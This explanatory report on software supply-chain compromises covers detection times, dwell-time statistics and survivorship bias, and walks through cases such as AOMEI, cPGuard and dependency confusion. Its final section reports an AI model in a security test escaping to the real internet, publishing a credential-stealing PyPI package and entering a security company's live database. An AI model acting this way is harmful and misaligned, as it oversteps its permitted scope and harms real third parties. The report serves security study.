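Security companies now inspect new packages soon after developers publish them. On 8 October 2026, researchers detected a malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents, about 11 minutes after it appeared, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm links the malware to Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their other packages.

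Tensorlake's package has about 12,000 downloads a week, so at the usual rate about a dozen people or machines would have downloaded it in those 11 minutes. Even very fast discovery leaves many victims when a package is popular. If someone had caught the malicious code in LiteLLM as quickly, it would still have been downloaded about 4,000 times, instead of 40,000, at the rate it was spreading.

A later case tests Karpathy's guess. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python toolkit for building AI agents. As with LiteLLM, the malware ran from a .pth file whenever Python started, but this time the toolkit kept working. Three security companies, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, still caught it, as Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports. Scanners would therefore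 probably have found the LiteLLM malware even without the mistake. But by November these companies had known for eight months that attackers used .pth files this way, so they might have needed longer in March.

PyPI quarantined the first version, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded a second. The second version restored a file that the first had changed and gave the .pth file a name that suggested a diagnostic tool. An attacker who returns the same day is not trying to stay hidden for long. Stolen keys are useful within seconds, so a thief can accept discovery as long as enough machines install the package first.

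### Suppliers' servers caught within a day

The same speed is possible outside the registries. cPGuard is a security program for Linux servers that host websites, made by a company called OPSSHIELD. On 1 November 2026 at 15:38 UTC, an attacker began probing the company's billing website. Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, sets out the sequence that OPSSHIELD later published:

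1. At 16:34 the attacker registered as a customer under a false name and ordered a free trial.
2. At 21:17 the attacker installed cPGuard on a server of their own to study how it talked to the company.
3. At 21:40 and 21:51 cPGuard flagged and banned that server.
4. By 22:58 the attacker could run commands on the billing and licensing server.
5. From 02:04 to 02:09 on 2 November the attacker used a stolen key to upload fake updates.
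6. Customers' servers installed the fake updates from 02:08 to 03:20.

About 2,950 servers ran the fake update with full administrator rights. The update copied files of password hashes, login keys and command histories, and left a backdoor. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* reports that it sent the stolen files to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker could collect them. A customer watching the network would thus have seen the software connecting to its own maker's server, as M.E.Doc's customers would have in 2017.

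The two bans were the first recorded alarm, a little over four hours before the fake updates. The supplier's own product issued them against the attacker's machine. But a security program presumably bans many addresses, and odd behavior by a trial customer gives little reason to suspect a break-in at the company.

It is less certain that the exposure lasted only 70 minutes. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says the company detected the attack within 12 hours of the updates' launch. It also lists log entries to help customers identify the malicious versions. These run from 02:46 to 12:46 on 2 November, so if they come from a real server, fake updates were still arriving ten hours after the first one. However, the entries may be only illustrations, and the later notice has the more detailed timeline. It is also unclear whether the installations stopped because OPSSHIELD acted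 or because the attacker had finished.

Two other suppliers had a similarly short exposure. In January 2026 attackers sent malware through the update servers of the antivirus program eScan. The security company Morphisec says it blocked the malware at its customers within hours, while eScan says its own monitoring found the problem and it isolated the affected servers within one hour (Infosecurity Magazine, *eScan Antivirus Supply Chain Breach Delivers Signed Malware*). The malware also stopped infected machines from receiving eScan updates, which a supplier can notice. On 16 November hackers used Optimizely, a service companies use to test versions of their web pages, to put malicious code on at least 178 popular websites. The attack lasted about 16 hours, according to Cimpanu (2026), *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites*.

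### AOMEI Backupper, altered for minutes at a time

AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program, regularly fetches promotional pop-ups from the servers of its maker, AOMEI, a company registered in Hong Kong. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered the files that control these pop-ups and restored the genuine ones five to ten minutes later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) reports that Google's researchers and Mandiant had not previously encountered a supply-chain compromise with such short periods of tampering.

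Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, explain how the pop-ups worked. The three work for ManageEngine, a software company that sells endpoint detection. Two small files on AOMEI's servers controlled the process:

1. The first file told Backupper which package to download and what checksum the package should have.
2. The second file told Backupper's notification program which page in that package to open.

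Neither file carried a signature, so Backupper could not tell whether AOMEI had written it. The attackers changed the address in the first file to point to their own package and put that package's checksum beside it, so the package passed the check. Codecov's customers could detect an altered script because Codecov kept the checksums on a separate service. The attackers used the second file to make the notification program open a page in a one-by-one-pixel window. The page started a program that installed a backdoor and Radmin, a legitimate remote-control product.

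On 28 May ManageEngine's software recorded AOMEI Backupper installing Radmin on the machines of two unconnected customers in different countries. Both customers ran ManageEngine's software in audit mode, which logs suspicious behaviour without blocking it, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor*. Ten days later, on 7 June, one of them asked ManageEngine about the activity, and ManageEngine told AOMEI the same day.

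By then the attackers' program had deleted itself, and VirusTotal had no record of its hash. The endpoint logs still showed which program had started which, where each file had been and who had signed it. Backupper had unpacked the attackers' program with its normal pop-up routine and put it in the usual folder, whereas separate malware on the machine would have left different log entries.

AOMEI replied that someone must have altered the content on its way to the customers. The researchers disagreed, because both machines had used encrypted connections to AOMEI's own addresses, from different countries and over unrelated networks. But when the researchers downloaded the files from the same addresses, they got clean copies, which seemed to support the company. In 2020, Volexity had similarly had a suspect server and no explanation, and had decided not to report it.

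ManageEngine's researchers instead searched VirusTotal for a product name that the attackers' program contained, and found a matching file. They confirmed that it was malicious and began checking AOMEI's servers continuously. On 16 July they caught a malicious version that disappeared after a few minutes. AOMEI said that its first review had found no evidence of a break-in. Mandiant contacted the company on 17 July, and on 20 July Google and Mandiant caught the servers delivering malware again. This time the attackers also made machines send them a scrambled form of the user's Windows password, a technique that worked even where security software blocked the malware. AOMEI said on 29 July that it had taken corrective action.

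According to AOMEI's account in Martin and Greig (2026), *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, the company investigated after the June warning and fixed some possible weaknesses but could not find the cause. It said its staff found traces in the server logs only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of the July tampering. This is believable because the genuine files were back in place whenever anyone looked. AOMEI did not respond to the claim that it had first blamed tampering in transit.

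The short windows were hard to catch with infrequent scans. Researchers have confirmed three. If each lasted ten minutes, an outside scanner that downloaded the files once a day would have had about a 2% chance of catching any of them. Hourly downloads would have raised the chance to 42%, and downloads every five minutes would have caught all three. Google thinks there were probably other windows that nobody saw, which would raise the first two figures.

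The short windows also reduced the number of victims. If every copy of Backupper asked for new pop-ups once a day, three windows would have reached only about 2% of them. That is enough for a spy who needs access to a few organisations, but not for a thief who profits from volume. Google did not find that the attackers had picked their victims in advance. The malware went to any machine that checked in, then stopped if the machine was in China, if its location could not be determined, or if it had certain security products. Confirmed victims included IT and telecommunications companies and universities in 11 countries.

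The exposure time was between 77 and 106 days, from some day in April to the capture on 16 July. The recognition gap was 49 days from the first log entry to that capture, or ten days if ManageEngine's first message to AOMEI counts as recognition. The attackers struck at least twice after that message. Google and ManageEngine published their reports in mid-October, about eleven weeks after AOMEI said it had acted. Google had notified the victims it could identify, but other users had no reason to check their machines, and cleaning the servers did not remove the backdoor from computers that already had it. On 20 October AOMEI had still not worked out which customers to warn.

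ManageEngine sells the product that made the first record, so it benefits from the story, but Google's separate capture and AOMEI's confirmation support the main points. The discovery took some luck, because two unrelated customers of the same security company had to check for pop-ups within the same few minutes, and one of them had to ask about a log entry even though nothing had been blocked. If only one machine had recorded the installation, AOMEI's first explanation would have been much harder to refute.

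### Other attackers who held back

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. Attackers broke into the company that hosted its website and changed the responses that some copies of the program received when they checked for updates. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* describes a roughly six-month compromise by Lotus Blossom, a group that spies on chosen targets. Most users still received genuine updates, so comparing their copies with the official release would have shown nothing wrong. The attackers also held stolen credentials that still worked after the first clean-up. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the case became public in February 2026.

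A first clean-up also seems to have failed at a regional marketing firm that served other organisations. The Chinese group APT24 compromised the firm repeatedly during a three-year espionage campaign, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cyberspies Deploy ‘BadAudio’ Malware via Supply Chain Attacks*.

QuickFox, a VPN for Chinese people living abroad, stayed compromised longer. Attackers added two lines of code to a file in its Windows installer between 25 July and 13 August 2025, and the security company Fortinet made the compromise public a year later. The added code listed the programs running on the machine. It stopped if Steam, a games service, was running, and continued only if at least one of 26 other programs was, mostly tools for programmers, cryptocurrency wallets and business software. An analyst who ran the installer on an empty test machine would therefore have seen very little.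 The backdoor that followed also listed the running programs, so the attackers could sort their victims a second time. The Hacker News' *QuickFox Supply Chain Attack Delivers FDMTP Backdoor via Trojanized Windows Installer* (2026) describes the full sequence.

The attack on DAEMON Tools, a program that lets Windows use a disk image as if it were a disk, reached more people. From 8 April 2026, the official website offered altered installers with the developer's valid signature. Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026) reports several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries, but only about a dozen machines received further malware. Kaspersky identified the compromise in early May and has not linked it to any known group. The CCleaner attack of 2017 followed a similar pattern, exposing many machines for about four weeks but targeting very few of them. Techzine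 notes that Kaspersky compared the DAEMON Tools attack with the one on 3CX, whose customers were exposed for a similar period.

The longest delay in this group is also the hardest to check. In 2025 the security company Sansec reported that 21 extensions for Magento, software for running online shops, contained a backdoor that attackers had added six years earlier and first used that April. An unused backdoor makes no connections and starts no programs, so behavioural detection has nothing to record. Someone could have found this one earlier only by reading the extensions' code. If Sansec's dates are right, the attackers exposed the backdoor themselves by using it.

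### What separates the two groups

The table arranges the cases by the channel the attackers used and by how much they did with their access. The figures are exposure times.

| | Attacked every machine at once | Attacked few machines, or for a few minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Tensorlake, 11 minutes; LiteLLM, 48 minutes | event-stream, 46 days |
| Supplier's own website or update server | eScan, a few hours; cPGuard, up to 12 hours | DAEMON Tools, about 4 weeks; AOMEI, 77 to 106 days; QuickFox, about a year |

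Registries help defenders because they publicly serve the same file to everyone, so a scanner can download and check each new version. There are only a few ways to make code run at installation or startup, which narrows the search, and code that steals password files looks similar from one theft to the next. A supplier's own server, by contrast, can respond differently to different customers, and usually no outsider keeps copies of what it sent.

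However, the attackers' restraint seems to matter more than the channel. cPGuard's and eScan's update servers were as private as AOMEI's, yet both attacks ended within a day. event-stream was in a public registry, but its malicious code harmed only one wallet's users and lasted more than six weeks. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, and attackers who wanted secrecy may also have been more skilled. The thieves needed only a day to succeed, so their short exposure times are weak evidence of how quickly defenders would notice an attacker who wanted to stay.

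The backdoor in television boxes made by the Chinese company Videostrong is an exception to the pattern, because it was widespread and active yet lasted for years. Google reported on 3 November 2026 that Videostrong had deliberately built it into the firmware of more than 1.3 million Android devices and sold access to criminals, who used the boxes to fake ad views and route strangers' internet traffic through the owners' homes. Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes* notes that Google did not call this a supply-chain attack, because no outsider had broken in. But, as with Crypto AG's machines, the backdoor reached its victims through a product they trusted.

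Videostrong was a certified manufacturer, so its boxes had to pass Google's security tests. The company disguised its code and loaded the malicious part only after the box first started, according to Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026). The backdoor also turned off Google's check of newly installed apps, and it came back after a restart if the owner removed it. The date Videostrong began doing this is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate an exposure time. Google says the company rebuilt the malware in late 2024, possibly in response to action against an earlier botnet called BadBox, as iTnews' *Chinese Videostrong botnet hit Android TV boxes in Australia* reports.

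All that activity was visible on the owners' home networks, but hardly anyone runs endpoint detection on a television box or reads a home router's logs. The owners also lost little to the fraud, because advertisers paid for the fake views and the boxes still played films. Google and its partners took the botnet's servers offline in late October, and Google has since changed how it checks the firmware of certified Android TV devices.

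## How long compromises stay hidden, and the cases nobody has found

Other cases besides Videostrong lack a start date. The table lists 17 of the best-documented compromises, from the longest exposure time to the shortest. For nine of them, nobody has established when the attackers reached the supplier. Dwell time here starts on the day they did, and all three measures end when somebody recognised the supplier's product as malicious.

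| Case, with year of recognition | Dwell time at the supplier | Exposure time | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 2020 | 49 years 8 months, from the purchase | Unknown | About 46 years |
| Juniper's decryption flaw, 2015 | Unknown | About 39 months | Unknown |
| X_TRADER, 2023 | Unknown | 526 days | Unknown |
| Webmin, 2019 | About 16 months | At least 397 days | Over 7 months, if an administrator did flag the code in 2018 |
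| QuickFox, 2026 | Unknown | About a year | Unknown |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | 681 to 711 days, by the SEC's account | 263 days | 195 to 225 days |
| AOMEI, 2026 | Unknown | 77 to 106 days | 49 days |
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Unknown | 74 days | 40 days, if the May ransomware counts |
| Codecov, 2021 | Unknown | 60 days | A few hours |
| event-stream, 2018 | At least 72 days | 46 days | 22 days |
| xz, 2024 | 882 days, from the first patch | 34 days | 25 to 31 days |
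| CCleaner, 2017 | 185 days | 28 days | 23 days |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | Unknown | About 4 weeks | Unknown |
| 3CX, 2023 | About 244 days | 21 days | 7 to 20 days |
| NetSarang, 2017 | Unknown | 17 days | Under 17 days |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Under a day | 12 hours at most | Under a day |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Unknown | 48 minutes for one release | About half an hour |

Where the dwell time is unknown, it was at least as long as the exposure time, because attackers must get into a supplier before they can distribute malicious code through it. It was probably often much longer. Piriform's intruders were inside for 157 days before they released the malicious CCleaner, and Jia Tan worked on xz for 848 days before releasing the backdoored version. Customers had no malicious code to find in those months, and evidence at the suppliers did not always survive, as at M.E.Doc and Webmin.

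The median exposure time of the 16 cases with a known figure is 53 days, but that is not typical of supply-chain compromises. These cases became well known because the supplier was famous, the damage was great or the attackers had stayed unusually long. A quick theft through a minor package rarely gets as much attention.

### What the published figures measure

Studies with larger samples give figures from about three hours to more than eight months. They differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

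*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), an early study, reports the longest times for package registries. It examined malicious packages that attackers had published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between November 2015 and November 2019, and measured the time from upload to the publication of a security advisory. The median was 67 days, but a few packages lasted for years, which raised the average to 209 days. The longest-lived package, at 1,216 days, came from an attacker who had taken over an abandoned project.

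Ohm and colleagues knew of 469 malicious packages but could study only 174, because registries delete such packages and the researchers had to find surviving copies in mirrors, archives and research collections. They found copies of 90% of the known malicious RubyGems packages but only 29% of those from npm. Their average therefore depends partly on which packages other people had saved.

The times look far shorter in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. In each, somebody used a maintainer's stolen password or publishing token to release malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none is known to have lasted longer than two and a half days.

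The newer figure of 3.1 hours is about 500 times shorter than the older one of 67 days, but the two studies looked at different attacks. In the older sample, 61% of the packages imitated the name of a real package and relied on people mistyping it, so some may have had few users who could notice a problem. A hijacked version of a popular package reaches thousands of machines within minutes. Santos-Grueiro's definition also excludes event-stream and xz, because their maintainers voluntarily handed over the right to publish, so the newer figure leaves out these patient attackers. Some malicious packages in registries still go undetected for a long time, such as the one in *CHASE* that stole Amazon credentials.

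Even for a single attack, published times vary with when counting starts and stops. FutureSearch's record of the LiteLLM attack gives 48 minutes from the upload of version 1.82.8 until an engineer found the malicious file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with 79 minutes until the first report and 72 minutes from then until the registry acted. Earlier accounts put the response at about 40 minutes. The 79 minutes would fit FutureSearch's record if PyPI started counting with version 1.82.7 and that version went up about 13 minutes before 1.82.8. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, about three times the earlier figure. Malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.

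Registries can measure how quickly they respond to a report much better than how long the malware went unnoticed before it. PyPI (2025) handled more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. These percentages are timed from the report, so a package that went unnoticed for three years and was removed an hour after someone reported it counts as a fast case. An earlier review by PyPI (2024) separates the two periods and describes the total time online as falling from "months-and-days to hours-and-minutes". That trend covers only reported packages, and it would appear even if careful attackers' packages were staying online as long as ever, provided that the number of careless attackers was growing.

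Compromised code can also remain dangerous after it is recognized. Programs written in the Go language usually get their components through a proxy, a server that keeps its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) followed 390 suspect modules that appeared in both of its datasets. In June, 74 of their repositories were already gone from GitHub. When the researchers requested the modules from Go's proxy a month later, it was still serving some that GitHub no longer had, so developers could still install them.

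The longest averages come from companies that pay to recover from a breach. For IBM's annual study, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathers data from breached organisations. There were 602 of them in 2026, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average of 247 days per breach, 183 to identify it and 64 to contain it. Cycode, a company that sells software security tools, reports an average of 258 days for supply-chain compromises. If identification took the same share of that time, it averaged about 191 days.

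That figure may include many break-ins through a partner's stolen password, with no malicious release, because IBM groups compromised business partners with supply-chain compromises in its list of factors that raise costs. It is also an average, which a few very long cases can raise a great deal. It leaves out undiscovered breaches, since every organisation in the sample knew that it had been breached.

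Mandiant's median of 14 days is about one-eighteenth of IBM's figure. It covers the time from the break-in at the victim's own network to detection, excludes containment, and includes ransomware cases. Outsiders told 34% of the organisations about their intrusions, down from 43% the year before.

Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from the previous year's 11 days largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans working under cover as IT staff. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it observed, up from 8%. The median therefore rose partly because investigators found more long-running intrusions, whose absence from the data had kept it lower.

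### Why the found cases mislead

This problem is called survivorship bias, the error of treating recorded cases as representative of all cases. A supply-chain compromise is recorded only if someone discovers it, so the best-hidden ones are missing from the record.

Suppose that attackers began 200 supply-chain compromises 60 months ago. Careless attackers carried out half of them, with an average dwell time of two months, and careful attackers carried out the other half, with an average of 120 months. If the chance of discovery in each group is constant over time, the share found after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the group's average dwell time.

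1. Practically all 100 careless compromises have come to light, after two months on average.
2. Of the careful ones, 1 − e^(−60/120) have, which is about 39 of 100.
3. Those 39 are the careful attackers with the worst luck. Their compromises lasted about 28 months on average, because none could have lasted more than 60 and still be in the record.
4. An analyst who collects all 139 known cases finds an average of (100 × 2 + 39 × 28) ÷ 139, or about 9 months.
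5. The true average for all 200 is (2 + 120) ÷ 2, or 61 months.

The analyst would also underestimate the median duration, which is about 2.3 months for the 139 known cases but about six months for all 200.

Waiting longer before counting helps only slowly. The table repeats the calculation for counts made after one year and after twenty years.

| When the analyst counts | Careful compromises found | Average time hidden, all known cases | True average |
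|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 10 of 100 | 2.3 months | 61 months |
| After 5 years | 39 of 100 | 9 months | 61 months |
| After 20 years | 86 of 100 | 39 months | 61 months |

A year-by-year series of how long attacks stayed hidden would also seem to show defenders improving, even if they weren't, because recent attacks haven't had time to stay hidden for long. An attack that began twelve months ago can't yet have been hidden for three years.

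More seriously, an analyst can't work out from the known cases how many others there are. Suppose the 100 careful attackers were replaced by 807 extremely careful ones, whose compromises would stay hidden for 100 years on average. After 60 months, about 39 of these compromises would have come to light, after an average of 30 months. An analyst could hardly distinguish them from the 39 cases averaging 28 months in the original example. Yet about 768 compromises would still be hidden, compared with 61 in the original example.

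These numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that half of all real attackers are careful. Real chances of discovery also change over time, rising when an attacker becomes active or when other victims start searching, as SolarWinds' customers did in December 2020. But the calculation shows that the average time to discovery can be short among known cases even if many long compromises remain hidden.

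The bias affects advice as well as averages. In November 2025 the programmer William Woodruff urged developers to adopt a cooldown, which means refusing any package version until it is a set number of days old. Eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, and a seven-day cooldown 40.

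A cooldown helps protect against thieves because scanners and other users can find a malicious release while cautious developers wait. But both authors worked from attacks that somebody had already exposed and described. Customers installed SUNBURST for months without recognising it, so a week's cooldown would only have delayed the infection by a week.

### Who reports, and which flaws count

A discovered compromise enters the public record only if somebody publishes it. In *A tale of two cybers* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared public reports by security companies with those of independent research centres. The companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. Maschmeyer and his co-authors argue that company reports also serve as advertising,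 so a company has less reason to write about victims who will never be customers.

Much of the known history of supply-chain compromises comes from security companies, which explained the attacks on M.E.Doc, NetSarang, CCleaner, ASUS and AOMEI, usually with data from machines that ran their own products. A malicious update sent only to a few activists or a small country's journalists would have reached few such machines, and a company that noticed it would have little commercial reason to investigate. Companies do sometimes report attacks on people outside their usual market, as with the Chinese-language VPN QuickFox, but its users had been exposed for about a year by then.

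Some compromises may go unrecorded even after somebody has found and fixed them, because they look like accidental flaws. An attacker with access to a supplier's code can leave out one check on the length of a message and later exploit the error, instead of adding a backdoor that steals passwords. Ohm and colleagues point out that malicious code and accidentally flawed code can be technically identical, differing only in the programmer's intention.

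Anyone who later noticed that the check was missing would report it as an ordinary flaw. The supplier would fix it, a database would list it, and nobody would look for an intruder. A similar mistake may have delayed the discovery at Webmin, whose developers reportedly mistook the attacker's code for their own error.

*Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured the time from the first release of a flawed npm version to the flaw's appearance in a public database. The median was about 71 months, with little difference between critical and moderate flaws. Slow reporting explains part of this delay, so people may have known about some flaws long before publication. On the other hand, the calculation includes only flaws that eventually became public.

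A deliberate flaw would also be one of many. About 233,000 of the 1.08 million packages in that study, more than a fifth, had at least one known flaw among the components they depend on. If an attacker had planted a few of those flaws, the published records would give little indication of which ones.

### Tests with planted code

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel developers would notice planted flaws, and described the experiment in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*. In 2020 they sent the developers a few small patches under invented names. Each patch seemed to fix a minor problem but was meant to complete a serious flaw that already existed in part. Wu and Lu said that they told the maintainers about the flaw before any patch could enter the code.

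Kernel developers objected strongly when they learned of the experiment, because the researchers had used them as subjects without their consent and wasted the time of people who review thousands of genuine patches. In April 2021, after more faulty patches arrived from the university, senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred its contributions. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

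The two sides also disagreed about the result. Wu and Lu presented the experiment as evidence that an attacker could get such flaws into the kernel. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which speaks for kernel developers, investigated and concluded that the maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. The news site LWN counted three patches that contained a new flaw. A fourth was meant to, but the researchers made a mistake and the patch was correct. Maintainers accepted none of the three, though not always because they had seen the flaw.

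Three patches are too few to settle the matter. Even if half of all such patches got through, maintainers would have a one in eight chance of rejecting three in a row. The board's wider review may be more informative. It re-examined hundreds of the university's earlier good-faith patches and found dozens that were wrong. Reviewers had accepted those honest mistakes, and they would be no more likely to notice a deliberate, well-disguised one.

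Security researcher Alex Birsan tested companies and described the results in *Dependency Confusion* (2021). Companies often write components for internal use, and the names of some of these components had appeared in files that anyone could download. Birsan uploaded packages with the same names and high version numbers to npm, PyPI and RubyGems. Some of the companies' tools preferred the newer public version and installed his package. The package sent him a few details, such as the machine's name, inside DNS lookups, which companies rarely block.

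Birsan's code ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, with permission through either public reward programmes for finding security flaws or private agreements. The experiment showed that many well-defended companies would run a stranger's code without noticing where it came from. It doesn't give a dwell time, because Birsan reported the weakness to the companies himself so they could fix it.

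A registry could in principle estimate the share of attacks that stay hidden by planting code of its own. Suppose it secretly published 20 harmless imitations of careful attacks and its scanners found five. That would suggest the scanners catch about a quarter of such attacks. If they also caught ten real ones in the same period, there were probably about 40 in all, 30 of which the scanners missed. But the estimate would depend on how closely the imitations resembled real attacks. Testers can copy the methods of known attackers, and defenders have usually learned to look for those. An attack that used an unknown method might be much harder to find than any of the imitations.

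### RAND's study of a private stock of flaws

Measuring how long secrets last without this bias requires a list that includes secrets nobody has discovered. Ablon and Bogart (2017), who work for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used something close to such a list in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They got access to a private collection, covering 2002 to 2016, of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The flaws were zero-days, meaning that the software's maker had not published a fix when the collection's owners found them. The public still did not know about more than half of them. Ablon told reporters that earlier studies had relied on manufactured data or on flaws "that have already been discovered", as Threatpost's *zero days have staying power* reports.

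Because their data included unknown flaws, Ablon and Bogart could make a calculation that the analyst in the invented example could not. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts a patient still alive at the end of a study as having survived at least that long. In the invented example, the 100 careful compromises had stayed hidden for a total of about 4,720 months, counting 60 months for each of the 61 that nobody had found. Dividing that total by the 39 discoveries gives the correct average, about 120 months. Leaving out the 61 undiscovered compromises gives 28 months.

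Ablon and Bogart had enough information on 127 of the exploits to fit a model that, like the example, assumes a constant chance of discovery. These exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from the day the collection's owners found the flaw. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. If the chance of discovery were constant, a quarter would last less than about 2.0 years and a quarter more than about 9.6 years. The assumption therefore fits quite well, though somewhat more exploits were lost early than it predicts.

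By the same model, about 48% of such flaws would still be secret after five years. The 6.9-year average counts only from when the owners found each flaw, so the flaws were older than that. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. This is less than half the yearly loss that the 6.9-year average implies, perhaps because software upgrades sometimes made an exploit useless without anyone noticing the flaw.

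Ablon and Bogart found no characteristics that predicted whether an exploit's life would be long or short. Flaws did not become public sooner when they were severe or when the program was widely used, The Intercept (2017) reported. This weakens the hope that a popular program's many users will eventually expose its flaws, although a sample of 127 exploits may be too small to reveal a modest effect.

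The owners of the collection were much like an attacker who has planted a disguised flaw. They knew where the flaws were, could use them when they chose, and hoped nobody else would find them. A planted flaw may stay hidden longer than an accidental one because the attacker can choose a place where few people look. It may also be found sooner, because every change to a supplier's code leaves a record of who made it, which investigators used against Jia Tan. Conventional backdoors that contact a server give defenders much more to notice than either kind of flaw, so they would probably stay hidden for less than 6.9 years on average.

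In a talk about the study, Ablon (2017) cautioned that its results apply only to similar collections. She added that she and Bogart could compare one private collection only with public information, and that having several private collections would have been better. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the dataset small and possibly unusual. It also noted that a flaw can be discovered without being published, since another country's spies might find it and keep it secret. A supply-chain compromise can stay secret in the same way, as Crypto AG's did after Swiss intelligence learned of it.

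## 2026: AI agents as attackers and as detectors

On 18 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, published a package called mlflow-ui on PyPI during a security test that Anthropic thought had no connection to the internet. The package collected passwords and keys from machines that installed it. PyPI blocked it within an hour.

This is the first well-documented supply-chain attack by an AI agent, a system in which a language model works through a long task and chooses each step itself. Most of the details come from two Anthropic reports, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and the much longer *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). Anthropic was describing its own failure and had reasons to present it favorably, but it also released the session log, which is about a thousand pages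 long, and outsiders have checked parts of the story against public records.

### How the model got a package onto PyPI

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built it. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products, as it usually does when it measures what a model is capable of. Anthropic numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881:

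1. At action 30 the model reached the real internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise.
2. It read a document saying that a user at the fictional target company would regularly install a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI.
3. By action 69 it had settled on publishing its own malicious package under that name and waiting for the target to install it.
4. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email providers it tried wanted a phone number. It spent hundreds of actions on this problem and looked for money to buy a number. In the end it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.
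5. At around action 1,400 it began publishing the package, in three versions. Fifteen outside systems installed it.
6. One of the 15 leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.
7. It was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

Alex Birsan had exploited the same weakness in his dependency confusion experiment, but the model's code took much more data than his. According to *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of flawed and malicious packages, the package imitated MLflow, a popular Python package, and named "MLflow Community" as its author. It ran when installed and again when a program loaded it. It sent out the machine's name, a list of running programs and all environment variables, which on a build server often include passwords. Then it downloaded a second stage that searched for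 database passwords and copied databases.

### Who stopped it, and how quickly

In its July account, Anthropic said the package was available for roughly one hour and that PyPI's own security systems removed it automatically. The German journalist Tanrıverdi later reported for the broadcaster ZDF, in *Forscher stoppt Späh-Software von Anthropic*, that Kamil Mańkowski, a 29-year-old security researcher in Vienna, had played a part. Mańkowski runs an automated laboratory that analyses new Python packages and sends him up to 100 warnings a day. After it flagged mlflow-ui, he read the code, saw at once that it was malicious, and reported it to PyPI. The package was in quarantine 18 minutes later.

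That report's wording suggests that the 18 minutes began when Mańkowski sent his warning. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14* of his newsletter, instead counts them from the package's publication. He used PyPI's public log of changes, which puts the creation of mlflow-ui at 11:27 UTC, so the quarantine came at about 11:45. OSV's entry, published at 11:43, fits this timeline. If the 18 minutes did start with a warning sent at 11:43, the package was available for about 34 minutes. Both figures are well short of an hour. Anthropic has not explained its own estimate, and the registry's timestamps are better evidence.

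Mańkowski's role is consistent with Anthropic's word "automatically" if PyPI's software acted on his warning. It is less clear whether the package would have lasted much longer without him. He told ZDF that no AI does the analysis, so his system depends on him reading its warnings, and 11:27 UTC was early on a Saturday afternoon in Vienna. But Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to see what they do, and any of them could have reported it. A report might not have come quickly, though. The entries from Amazon's scanner in the OSV record are dated 28 July, ten days after the upload, although that may only be when Amazon filed them.

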